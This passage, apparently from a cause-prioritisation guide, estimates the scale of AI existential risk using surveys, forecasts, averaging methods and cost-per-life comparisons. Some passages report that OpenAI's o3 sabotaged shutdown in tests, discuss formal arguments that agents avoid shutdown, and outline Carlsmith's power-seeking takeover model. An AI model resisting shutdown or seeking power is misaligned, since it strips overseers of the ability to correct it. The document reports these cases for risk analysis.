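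*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* reports that Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of existential risks. This seems plausible, since governments that fail to cooperate on AI would probably handle engineered pandemics badly too. Nobody has a good way to measure the correlation, but the notes describe a simple check, which is to repeat the calculation for independent, fully correlated and fully anti-correlated risks and see whether the conclusion changes. In the table, removing the 10% risk is worth more than removing the 3% risk in every case, but the value of removing the 3% risk is much less certain and could be zero.

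*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects to the habit of treating existential risks as nearly independent. It argues that this habit makes it seem sensible to ask which risk is biggest and to divide the field into causes such as AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Risks may be correlated because they share a cause, such as hostility between great powers, and work on that cause could lower several of them together.

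### How people divide money between risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people take these interactions into account. They first worked out the best way to divide a budget between independent risks when each dollar spent on a risk lowers it by a fixed amount. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio between the current chance of surviving it and how much each dollar improves that chance. Spending on that risk raises its ratio, and once it matches the next lowest, the two risks should share the remaining money.

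Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one risk, 50% for a second and 80% for a third. Spending an entire budget of $100 million on either of the first two would raise the chance of surviving it by 40 percentage points, but spending it on the third would add only 10. The best plan is to spend $87.5 million on the first risk, $12.5 million on the second and nothing on the third. This raises the chance of surviving all three from 8% to about 24%, compared with less than 18% if the budget were split evenly.

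Elga and colleagues give a counterintuitive example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

In the first experiment, 783 Americans who had passed an attention check played the director of an organization that reduces existential risk. Each had a hypothetical $100 million to divide between three independent risks, and saw how likely each disaster was and how much spending the full budget on it would lower that likelihood. Their goal was to minimize the chance that any of the disasters happened. Each participant did six such tasks from a set of 120.

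On average, participants spread the money too evenly. Entropy, which measures how evenly an allocation is spread, was 1.03 for their allocations and 0.83 for the best ones. They responded fairly well to how much good the money would do, but too little to how deadly each risk already was. When Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the choices, with one weight for each consideration, they found that participants gave the effect of spending about 80% of its ideal weight, but the chance of survival only about 27%.

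A second experiment tested whether the wording explained these results. One group of 797 people saw how much spending would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, rather than how much it would lower the chance of the disaster. Another group, of 492, also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each survival chance, so they didn't have to do the key calculation themselves. Neither change improved people's choices. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of that group's recruits failed the attention check, compared with about a third elsewhere. Even those who passed chose much as participants had in the first experiment.

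An even split can be sensible when nobody knows which risk is larger, but these participants had exact numbers. Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers compare complete spending plans rather than individual projects, with each plan labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk. They also note that policymakers might choose differently from the public, and that in reality extra spending usually brings diminishing returns.

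The tasks involved far greater dangers than most people think humanity faces, because the researchers drew survival chances at random from between 1% and 99%. When Elga posted the study on the EA Forum, a commenter pointed out that the disasters in its illustrated example had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. If each risk is 10% or lower, the commenter argued, one can add up the reductions and fund whatever removes the most percentage points per dollar.

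Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the lower chance does 10% more good than an equal improvement in the higher one. If the lower chance is 80%, the advantage is about 24%. Elga called the difference modest for risks that humanity has more than a 90% chance of surviving. For risks of 10% and 3%, reducing the larger one has an advantage of about 8%, so work on the smaller risk would be better if each dollar removed 10% more risk there, though few people can estimate the effect of safety spending that precisely.

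Small risks become more serious when people face them repeatedly. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment in which participants played 100 trials with extinction risks of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, and lost their accumulated bonus if they drew the extinction outcome. Even at a constant 2.5% per trial, a participant who did nothing to reduce the risk would have about an 8% chance of surviving all 100.

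## Choosing the probability of an AI catastrophe

Scale is probability times stakes, so measuring the scale of the AI problem requires choosing a probability. Published estimates cover almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers from AI, lists estimates by well-known people from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Part of the gap comes from real disagreement about AI, and the rest from people considering different events, using different time periods or assuming different amounts of safety work.

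### Which event

The probability must be for the event that would cause the harm it is multiplied by. An estimate that multiplies by 8 billion deaths should use the probability that AI kills everyone, while one that multiplies by the value of humanity's whole future should use the probability of an existential catastrophe. The second probability is higher because it also includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia.

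The same people can give a much higher probability to a catastrophe than to extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results of a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) gave 9% and 1%. Using the probability of catastrophe as the probability of extinction would therefore overstate the risk of extinction about threefold with the experts' estimates and ninefold with the superforecasters'.

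Disempowerment is more difficult to handle because many surveys combine it with extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of this probability is literal extinction, and that the share may be low because some respondents wrote in other outcomes. The 5% is therefore a reasonable input for a longtermist estimate but probably too high as the chance that everyone dies.

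Ord's estimate of one in ten is ambiguous in a different way. It covers existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence", but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord never says exactly what this includes. Ord writes mainly about a system that seizes control, but also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. If the estimate excludes the last two, Ord's total for AI should be higher.

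A high probability of catastrophe can be weak evidence about extinction if the definition of catastrophe includes much milder outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it involved more than $100 billion in financial losses, damage on a civilizational scale to something like democracy, or more than a million deaths, a threshold about one eight-thousandth of the toll of extinction.

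Adding up the 24 figures would also be a mistake. Eighteen risks of 10% would sum to 180%, but the chance of at least one occurring would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

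### Over what period

Grace and colleagues asked one random group of researchers how likely AI was to ever cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and another how likely it was to do so within 100 years. The median answer in both groups was 5%. The means were also close, at 16.2% with no time limit (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) and 14.4% within 100 years (*The AI Risk Spectrum*). Researchers may expect nearly all of the danger to fall within 100 years, or they may have answered from a general level of worry and paid little attention to the time limit, or perhaps both.

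The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the newest panel, a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Like the 2022 tournament, it defined a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe, if AI advances rapidly, at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

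On these figures, about half of the century's risk comes after 2050. A donor whose project would affect only the systems built in the next few years can't count the full 10% as the problem they are working on, unless early success would also make later systems safer.

Because the danger may peak during the transition to advanced AI, a 5% risk by 2070 need not mean a 10% risk by 2120. When comparing AI with a problem measured over a longer period, it is safer to shorten that period than to extend the AI forecast.

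### How much safety work to assume

Some estimates are conditional on a particular technology arriving. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to judge the long-run results. The median probability of an "extremely bad" result, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%. Somebody who thought there was an 80% chance of such machines this century, and who took 9% as the risk if they came, would multiply the two and enter 7.2%.

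In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger from power-seeking AI into six steps: (1) by 2070, it becomes feasible to build powerful AI systems that act on plans of their own; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems with the right goals are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the flawed systems seek power over humans; (5) this grows until humanity has lost all power; and (6) the loss is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the probability of each step, given the ones before it, yields an unconditional probability of catastrophe, because the first step accounts for the chance that the technology never arrives or arrives after 2070.

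Estimates can also be conditional on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Treating these as the only two possibilities, and as equally likely, gives 6%.

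Shorter-range forecasts help a little in weighing the two scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an earlier survey of the same panel. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. When the survey was done, AI could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. Even completing eight-hour software tasks would fall well short of the rapid scenario, in which AI also matches the best people at physical work.

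Of the conditions behind a forecast, people most often overlook how much safety work the forecaster assumes. A forecaster who says 10% has usually allowed for what companies and governments will do. In the 2026 survey, some panellists expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their probabilities are low partly because they expect a great deal of future effort.

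This matters because neglectedness also depends on effort. Solvability is the share of the *remaining* risk that more resources would remove, so scale has to be the risk left after the resources the assessor counts under neglectedness. Suppose AI would pose a 30% risk if nobody worked on safety. At the present rate, the world will spend $1 billion on safety over the next decade, reducing the risk to 15%. If governments respond as a forecaster expects, spending will reach $10 billion and the risk will fall to 10%. Suppose also that doubling spending from either level would remove a fifth of the remaining risk, and that a small increase would have a proportional effect. The table shows what an extra $10 million appears to achieve.

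| Risk entered as scale | Spending counted under neglectedness | Risk removed by an extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (present efforts continue) | $1 billion | 0.03 percentage points |
| 10% (expected response) | $10 billion | 0.002 percentage points |
| 30% (no safety work) | $1 billion | 0.06 percentage points |
| 10% (expected response) | $1 billion | 0.02 percentage points |

The first two rows are each internally consistent, and they differ because they describe different futures. A donor should use the row for the future they expect. In the third row, the donor gets credit for removing risk that existing work will remove anyway, which doubles the answer. The mistake in the last row is the easiest to make, because it combines a published forecast with today's spending. It makes the donation look ten times as good as it would be in the future the forecaster has in mind. Money spent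 early may still do more than money spent late, for example by training people who will be useful when governments do respond, but that is a claim about solvability and needs a separate argument.

Saeri and colleagues come closest to asking the question in the form an assessor needs. In their business-as-usual scenario, organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. This matches a neglectedness figure that counts only existing efforts. In a second scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Between the first scenario and the second, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome falls from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 17% to 9% for misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. The drop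 gives some indication of what society as a whole might achieve, but it can't be converted into a return per dollar.

### Whose estimate to use

The best-known estimates come from quite different groups. 80,000 Hours gives the figures for Carlsmith, the reviewers of his report, and the superforecasters who later considered its question.

| Who and when | Event and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
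| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, next 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| Carlsmith's reviewers, 2021 | Same | 0.00002% to above 77% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Same | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's question | Median 0.3%, then 1% after discussion |
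| 1,321 of the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Experts in Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities by late 2030, business as usual | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

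Forecasts made before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because the forecasters had not seen what the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 could do. 80,000 Hours thinks the progress since those forecasts probably raises the risk, because it leaves less time to solve the problems.

AI researchers know the technology, and their answers don't seem to come from a worried minority. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey without mentioning risk, and 15% took part. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability, 5%, as other respondents.

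It is unclear how well the researchers can forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better than people, and others when machines could take over every *occupation*. The two events are nearly the same, yet the forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116. Answers to the extinction questions were also inconsistent. The median probability was 5% for AI causing human extinction or disempowerment in any way, but 10% for this happening because people cannot control advanced AI. The narrower event can't be more likely, so a twofold difference between survey answers may mean very little.

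People may also be bad at expressing small probabilities. In one experiment, members of the public saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines the researchers' 5%. Somebody who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures, which would be surprising if careful thought made the risk look negligible.

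Superforecasters have a better record than most experts, but only on questions that resolve within a few years. Nobody has a record on questions about 2100. Discussion raised their estimate for Carlsmith's question from 0.3% to 1%, which suggests that the first figure was low partly because they were unfamiliar with the arguments. The tournament's AI experts don't provide a firm estimate either. Their median was 3%, with a 95% confidence interval around it of 0.49% to 10%.

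The people who have thought longest about the danger give some of the highest figures. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. They know the arguments well, but most people who found those arguments weak would have chosen another career. Self-selection can push estimates higher still. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before the event began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

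No group is both well informed and free of this kind of selection. It seems reasonable to give some weight to each and to be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on trusting only one. Ord says each estimate in *The Precipice* could easily be three times too high or too low, so his range for AI is about 3% to 30%, which still excludes the superforecasters' estimates.

### Doubts about the arguments behind the numbers

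Some critics object to estimating this probability at all, arguing that even AI experts have no sound technical basis for such predictions. AI Impacts grants that the figures are rough but replies that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already guessing how large the harms and benefits will be, and stating the guess at least lets others criticize it.

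A more specific challenge is to the claim that AI systems would try to seize power. The usual argument for this claim is that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with many different goals would seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) replies that this argument doesn't establish enough to support the fear of catastrophe. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Supporting the fear of catastrophe would require showing that a wide range of AI systems would probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

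Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have somewhat flawed goals but sees little evidence of flaws on that scale. In a standard example, an AI system gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Many of the documented cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple programs, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys instead of opening chests.

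Formal results have not settled the matter. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a mathematical model, most possible sets of preferences favour keeping options open, and so avoiding shutdown, which leaves an agent with only one option. Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. Dreamland offers so many options that, by the same reasoning, most agents would go there. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix. But if a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, we can't learn much about what it would do by counting its options.

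This weakens one of the main reasons for a high probability estimate, but a model's reply in a conversation is poor evidence of how it will act when it has a task to complete. 80,000 Hours cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged attempts to shut it down, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Such incidents are far less serious than a bid for world domination, but they show that a model's good behaviour can be unreliable.

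Thorstad also sets a higher standard than a modest estimate needs. A 5% risk requires only a small chance that some advanced systems, not necessarily most, are dangerous and that nobody stops them. Six steps with a 60% chance each would give a total of about 4.7%. If Thorstad persuaded a reader to lower the power-seeking step to 15%, the total would fall to about 1.2%. That is a large change, though no bigger than many of the differences between the groups in the table. It would not change the risk from people who use AI to seize power.

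Thorstad thinks that doubts like these make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. 80,000 Hours thinks that even a 1% chance of extinction is worth taking very seriously. Both can be right. Lowering an estimate from 5% to 1% cuts the problem's scale by a factor of five, but whether another problem then ranks higher depends on the rest of the comparison.

### Averaging different estimates

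Most people who look at this evidence will be unsure which estimate to believe. Suppose an assessor gives equal credence to two views, one putting the risk at 1% and the other at 20%. Imagine 200 worlds, with the first view correct in 100 of them and the second correct in the other 100. A catastrophe happens in one of the first 100 worlds and 20 of the second, or 21 out of 200. The assessor's overall probability is therefore 10.5%, the arithmetic mean of the two estimates.

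The geometric mean, which is the square root of 1% × 20%, is only about 4.5%. It would predict 9 catastrophes in the 200 worlds, fewer than half the right number. In general, if an assessor gives views 1, 2 and so on the credences w₁, w₂ …, and the risk on each view is p₁, p₂ …, the probability to use is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The median is also the wrong measure because it ignores how high the high estimates are. With equal credence in 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the median is 1% but the mean is about 7%. In Grace and colleagues' survey, answers to the question with no time limit had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so using the mean instead of the median would more than triple the scale of the problem.

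The geometric mean has the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from 11 people. If we take the middle of each range and replace open-ended answers with their bounds (80% for "above 80%"), the arithmetic mean is 41% and the geometric mean is 16%. If LeCun had said 0.000001% instead of 0.01%, the arithmetic mean would not noticeably change, but the geometric mean would fall to 7%. An estimate of expected losses should not halve because one person who already thought the risk negligible lowered their probability further.

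An assessor should weight each view by how much they trust it, rather than adopt a survey mean, which gives every respondent the same weight. Someone might give 40% credence to the superforecasters' 0.4%, 40% to a risk of 5% and 20% to the safety leaders' 25%. The result is about 7.2%, of which 5 percentage points come from the safety leaders' estimate. Whether the safety leaders deserve a weight of 20% or 5% therefore matters much more to the result than how close to zero the superforecasters' estimate is.

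Geometric averaging is useful when two people estimate the same quantity and tend to be wrong by some factor in opposite directions, because it can cancel their errors. If the true risk is 2%, for example, estimates of 1% and 4% have a geometric mean of 2%. But this is a way to work out what a single view implies. Any remaining doubt about which view is right requires an arithmetic mean.

One essay on AI risk argues that the arithmetic mean is still misleading. Its author, a health economist, asked 42 readers of online forums for the probability of each step in a chain like Carlsmith's. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of about 19%. The author then created 5,000 imaginary worlds by picking one person's answer at random for each step. About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, because a single low answer makes the whole product low and high answers for other steps can't make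 up for it. About one in twenty had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of the odds gave a risk of 1.6%, and the essay concludes that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world.

That conclusion can be true without reducing the scale of the problem. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible worlds have risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are fairly safe, and the geometric mean is 9%, but the average risk is 25%, which equals the product of the steps' average probabilities, 50% × 50%. This equality always holds when the steps are independent, so accounting for the uncertainty changes the spread of possible risks but not the expected risk.

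The method came from research on why nobody has detected alien civilizations, where it makes sense because the question is how likely one particular outcome is. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy contained billions of civilizations or none, the average number would be huge, but an empty sky would be no surprise. But the scale of a problem depends on the average loss, and a few very dangerous possible worlds can account for most of that loss.

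Picking each answer from a different person also assumes that the steps are independent, a weakness the author admits. Somebody who expects AI to be hard to align probably also expects it to be hard to contain. If the probabilities of the two steps in the example were always both low or both high, the only possible risks would be 1% and 81%, and the average would rise from 25% to 41%.

The essay argues more persuasively that finding out whether the danger is very low or very high would be valuable, because the two cases call for different policies. The same uncertainty can also distort an estimate of solvability. Suppose the person torn between 1% and 20% thinks the risk is 1% if AI is easy to make safe and 20% if it is hard, and that some extra safety work would remove a tenth of the risk in the first case but a hundredth in the second. The work then removes 0.1 percentage points in the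 first case and 0.2 in the second, an average of 0.15. Multiplying the average risk, 10.5%, by the average share removed, 5.5%, gives 0.58 percentage points, nearly four times the correct figure. An assessor can avoid this error by calculating the percentage points removed under each view and averaging those.

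## Counting only people alive now

The most modest way to measure the scale of an extinction risk is to multiply its probability by the number of people alive now. This requires no theory about people who don't exist yet and no forecast of how long humanity could last. It also uses the same units that health economists use for cancer and malaria.

### Deaths and life years

The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025 (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, *How many people die and how many are born each year?*). If AI has a 5% chance of killing them all, the expected deaths are 410 million. The 5% is only an illustration, because the survey question that produced it covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. With the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the expected deaths fall to about 31 million.

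Everyone alive today will die eventually, so extinction would deprive them of the years they have left. If the average person has 32.5 years left, 410 million expected deaths come to about 13 billion life years lost, and 31 million come to about 1 billion.

If all of the danger falls within the next 20 years, the 5% risk is equivalent to 20.5 million deaths a year. That is about a third of the 63 million deaths from all causes that Ritchie and Mathieu give for 2025. It is also 34 times the toll of malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024 according to the World Health Organization's news release *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025).

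| Cause | Deaths a year | Years lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 5% risk over 20 years | 20.5 million | 670 million |
| AI, 0.38% risk over 20 years | 1.6 million | 51 million |
| Malaria | 610,000 | 52 million |
| All causes | 63 million | 2.8 billion |

The years in the last two rows are the DALYs for 2023 from the Global Burden of Disease study. At a risk of 0.38%, AI causes over twice as many expected deaths as malaria but about the same number of lost years. Malaria kills almost half a million children a year (Ritchie, 2026, *What impact will climate change have on malaria?*), and a small child has roughly twice as many years to lose as the average person.

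The table somewhat favors malaria, because DALYs include years of illness and measure each early death against a long ideal lifespan. Subtracting the victims' ages from average life expectancy would put malaria's toll closer to 40 million years. This correction matters much less than the choice of probability, which changes AI from the same size as malaria to 13 times as large.

### Lewis's model

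*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) estimates the cost of saving a year of life for someone already alive by reducing existential risk. It tests the common assumption that reducing this risk is a priority only for those who accept the total view, on which the absence of happy future people is a loss. The five-step calculation covers extinction from any cause.

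1. The world has 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5.
2. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion life years in total.
3. The risk of extinction this century is 1%, spread evenly, which makes it 0.01% a year.
4. Spending $1 billion a year would remove 1% of the risk, taking it from 1% to 0.99% over the century. Lewis borrowed this assumption from an earlier analysis of biological risks.
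5. One year's spending therefore lowers that year's risk by about one in a million.

Multiplying 247 billion life years by one in a million gives 247,000 life years, at a cost of about $4,000 each. Lewis used ranges instead of single values for the uncertain inputs, which raised the expected saving to about 330,000 life years. The cost per life year was between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

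That mean is higher than the figure a donor needs. It averages the cost per life year across simulated cases, and that cost is enormous in cases where the money achieves very little. A donor who wants to save as many expected life years as possible should instead divide the spending by the average number of life years saved. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000 per life year.

The method for finding the 32.5 years is also crude, as Lewis acknowledges. Subtracting age from life expectancy at birth gives an 80-year-old minus 9.5 years to live. People who have reached 38 can also expect to live past 70.5, because they have already survived childhood. The true average is probably higher than 32.5 years, but if it were 40, the 13 billion life years in the earlier example would rise only to about 16 billion.

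The assumed risk affects the result far more. In the AI example, a 5% risk over 20 years is 0.25% a year, or 25 times Lewis's annual figure. If $1 billion still removed 1% of one year's risk, a life year would cost about $120 instead of $3,000. Lewis called the original inputs conservative by the standards of people who work on existential risk, and noted that rejecting them would be a disagreement more about facts than ethics.

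Using the $9,200 figure, Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk was less cost-effective than funding the best global health charities but more cost-effective than additional healthcare in rich countries. Lewis would have been suspicious if it had turned out to be the most cost-effective option, because the same cause would then be best whichever view of future people was correct.

Counting life years assumes that death is bad because of the life the person would otherwise have had, but not everyone agrees. The philosopher Jeff McMahan developed a rival account, on which a death is less bad if the victim has only a weak psychological connection to their future self. A two-year-old has hardly any such connection, so this account would shrink malaria's toll more than extinction's. The ancient Epicurean view is that death is not bad for the person who dies. Most of the harm in an ordinary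 death is then the grief of others, which a painless extinction would not cause because nobody would be left to grieve.

### Why an early catastrophe counts for more

Lewis's figures apply to a single year's spending against a single year's risk. Over a longer period, people alive now grow older and die of other causes, so a later catastrophe takes less from them. Let N be the number of people alive now, q(t) the probability that the catastrophe comes in year t, s(t) the share of today's people who would otherwise still be alive then, and e(t) the average number of years they would have left. The expected loss in life years is

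N × the sum over all years of q(t) × s(t) × e(t)

If everybody lived to exactly 80 and all ages were equally common today, the average person would have 40 years left. The table uses these assumptions to show how strong the effect is, giving the expected loss from a 5% chance of extinction at different dates.

| When extinction would come | People alive now who would still be living | Average years they would have left | Expected life years lost |
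|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8.2 billion | 40 | 16.4 billion |
| In 20 years | 6.2 billion | 30 | 9.2 billion |
| In 40 years | 4.1 billion | 20 | 4.1 billion |
| In 60 years | 2.1 billion | 10 | 1.0 billion |

People alive now would lose a quarter as many life years in a catastrophe 40 years from now as in one today, because only half of them would still be alive and each would lose half as many years. The expected loss would be about 12.6 billion life years if the 5% probability were spread evenly over the next 20 years, and 4.4 billion if it were spread evenly over a century.

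The correction therefore favours work on dangers that may arrive soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert, assuming rapid AI progress, put half of the century's risk of a mass-casualty AI catastrophe before 2050. If extinction risk were spread over time in the same way, the risk before 2050 would account for about four fifths of the expected life years lost among people now living. Someone who expects the dangerous period to begin in 2070 has little reason to worry on behalf of people alive today.

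Timing also affects the value of lasting progress. Some readers of Lewis's model took the $1 billion to be a single payment that would lower the risk for the whole century. On that reading, each dollar would be 100 times as effective if the people alive in each future year counted equally, but about 27 times as effective if only people alive today counted, using the simplified population above.

Applied strictly, the same rule excludes most of malaria's toll. A child who will die of malaria at the age of three in 2040 has not been born yet. Over the next year or two, bednets will mostly protect people who are already alive, but nearly all the children whom malaria would kill after the early 2030s are not yet born. The yearly comparison above includes them. Excluding them would make AI look much larger relative to malaria, but few people who worry about malaria would accept that as a reason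 to rank it lower.

One response is to count everyone who will be alive when the harm happens, but not the people who would have been born afterwards. Lewis mentions a related view, on which planting a bomb with a 1,000-year timer still wrongs the people it kills. A critic of Lewis's model replied that this view is hard to state in terms of particular people, because almost any action today changes who meets whom and when children are conceived, so no particular person is certain to exist in 1,000 years. The view has to be about however many people exist then, whoever they turn out to be.

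### A comparison in dollars per life

A 2022 EA Forum post roughly compared different kinds of work to test whether existential risk would still deserve priority if future people didn't matter. It measured each by the cost of saving one human life now, or of improving animal welfare by an equivalent amount.

| Work | Cost per life or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | $375 |
| Improving animal welfare | $450 |
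| Preventing engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bednets | $4,500 |

The AI figure assumes that the risk is 10% and that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would remove 1% of it. That would save 8 million expected lives (1% of 10% of 8 billion) for $3 billion, or $375 each. The spending assumption came from an estimate 80,000 Hours made several years earlier. The 1% in that estimate could mean either a share of the risk or a full percentage point, and the second reading would cut the cost per life to a tenth.

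On these assumptions, AI safety saves 12 times as many lives per dollar as bednets, but the result is sensitive to them. If the risk were below about 0.8% and the other assumptions were unchanged, bednets would save more lives per dollar. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, saving a life through AI safety would cost about $9,900. Even at a 10% risk, bednets would save more lives per dollar if the $3 billion removed less than a twelfth of 1% of that risk.

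The other rows show how much the ranking depends on guesses about solvability. The pandemic figure started from a paper that implied a cost of about $104,000 per life saved. The comparison took that estimate to be too conservative by a factor of 100, which amounts to assuming that about $2.5 billion would remove 1% of the risk. For nuclear war it assumed $25 billion for each 1%, although it described the two problems as equally solvable. If it had used $2.5 billion for both, the cost per life saved for nuclear war would have been $125, and nuclear war would have ranked first.

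The comparison treated tenfold or even hundredfold differences as within the error of such estimates, so it concluded that anyone who *strongly* favours reducing existential risk over other causes probably needs to care about future people.

The most important of several further objections from readers concerned diminishing returns. The first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk may do a lot of good, but if tens of billions follow, a donation today in effect only adds to the last dollars spent, each of which might do 10 to 100 times less good. A tenfold drop would raise the AI figure to $3,750 per life, nearly the same as bednets, and a hundredfold drop to $37,500.

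Another reader pointed out that the figures assume all 8 billion people will still be alive when the catastrophe happens. If the 10% risk were spread evenly over a century, about 40% of them would still be alive on average in the simplified population used earlier, and the cost per life would rise from $375 to about $940. Counting lives rather than years of life also puts bednets at a disadvantage. If a bednet saves a child 65 years of life and preventing extinction saves the average person 32.5, AI's original advantage of 12 to 1 falls to 6 to 1.

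The comparison also listed general work on existential risk at $125 to $1,250 per life. A reader noticed that this range came from a proposal about how much longtermist donors should be willing to pay for a reduction in risk, which does not prove that anybody can deliver the reduction at that price. The person who made the proposal said it was based on an afternoon of fairly clear thinking plus a few days of discussion, whereas GiveWell's estimates reflect years of work.

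Discounting the less rigorous estimates is reasonable, though nobody has a principled rule for how much. A donor who divided the AI figure's advantage over bednets by ten would still find the two options close, and one who divided it by a hundred would choose bednets.

Matching the cost-effectiveness of bednets is also a much harder standard than most public spending has to meet. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary government cost-benefit analysis already supports preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to longtermism. A government can accept that argument even if a donor who is free to save lives anywhere in the world still prefers to fund malaria prevention.

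### Counting the next few generations

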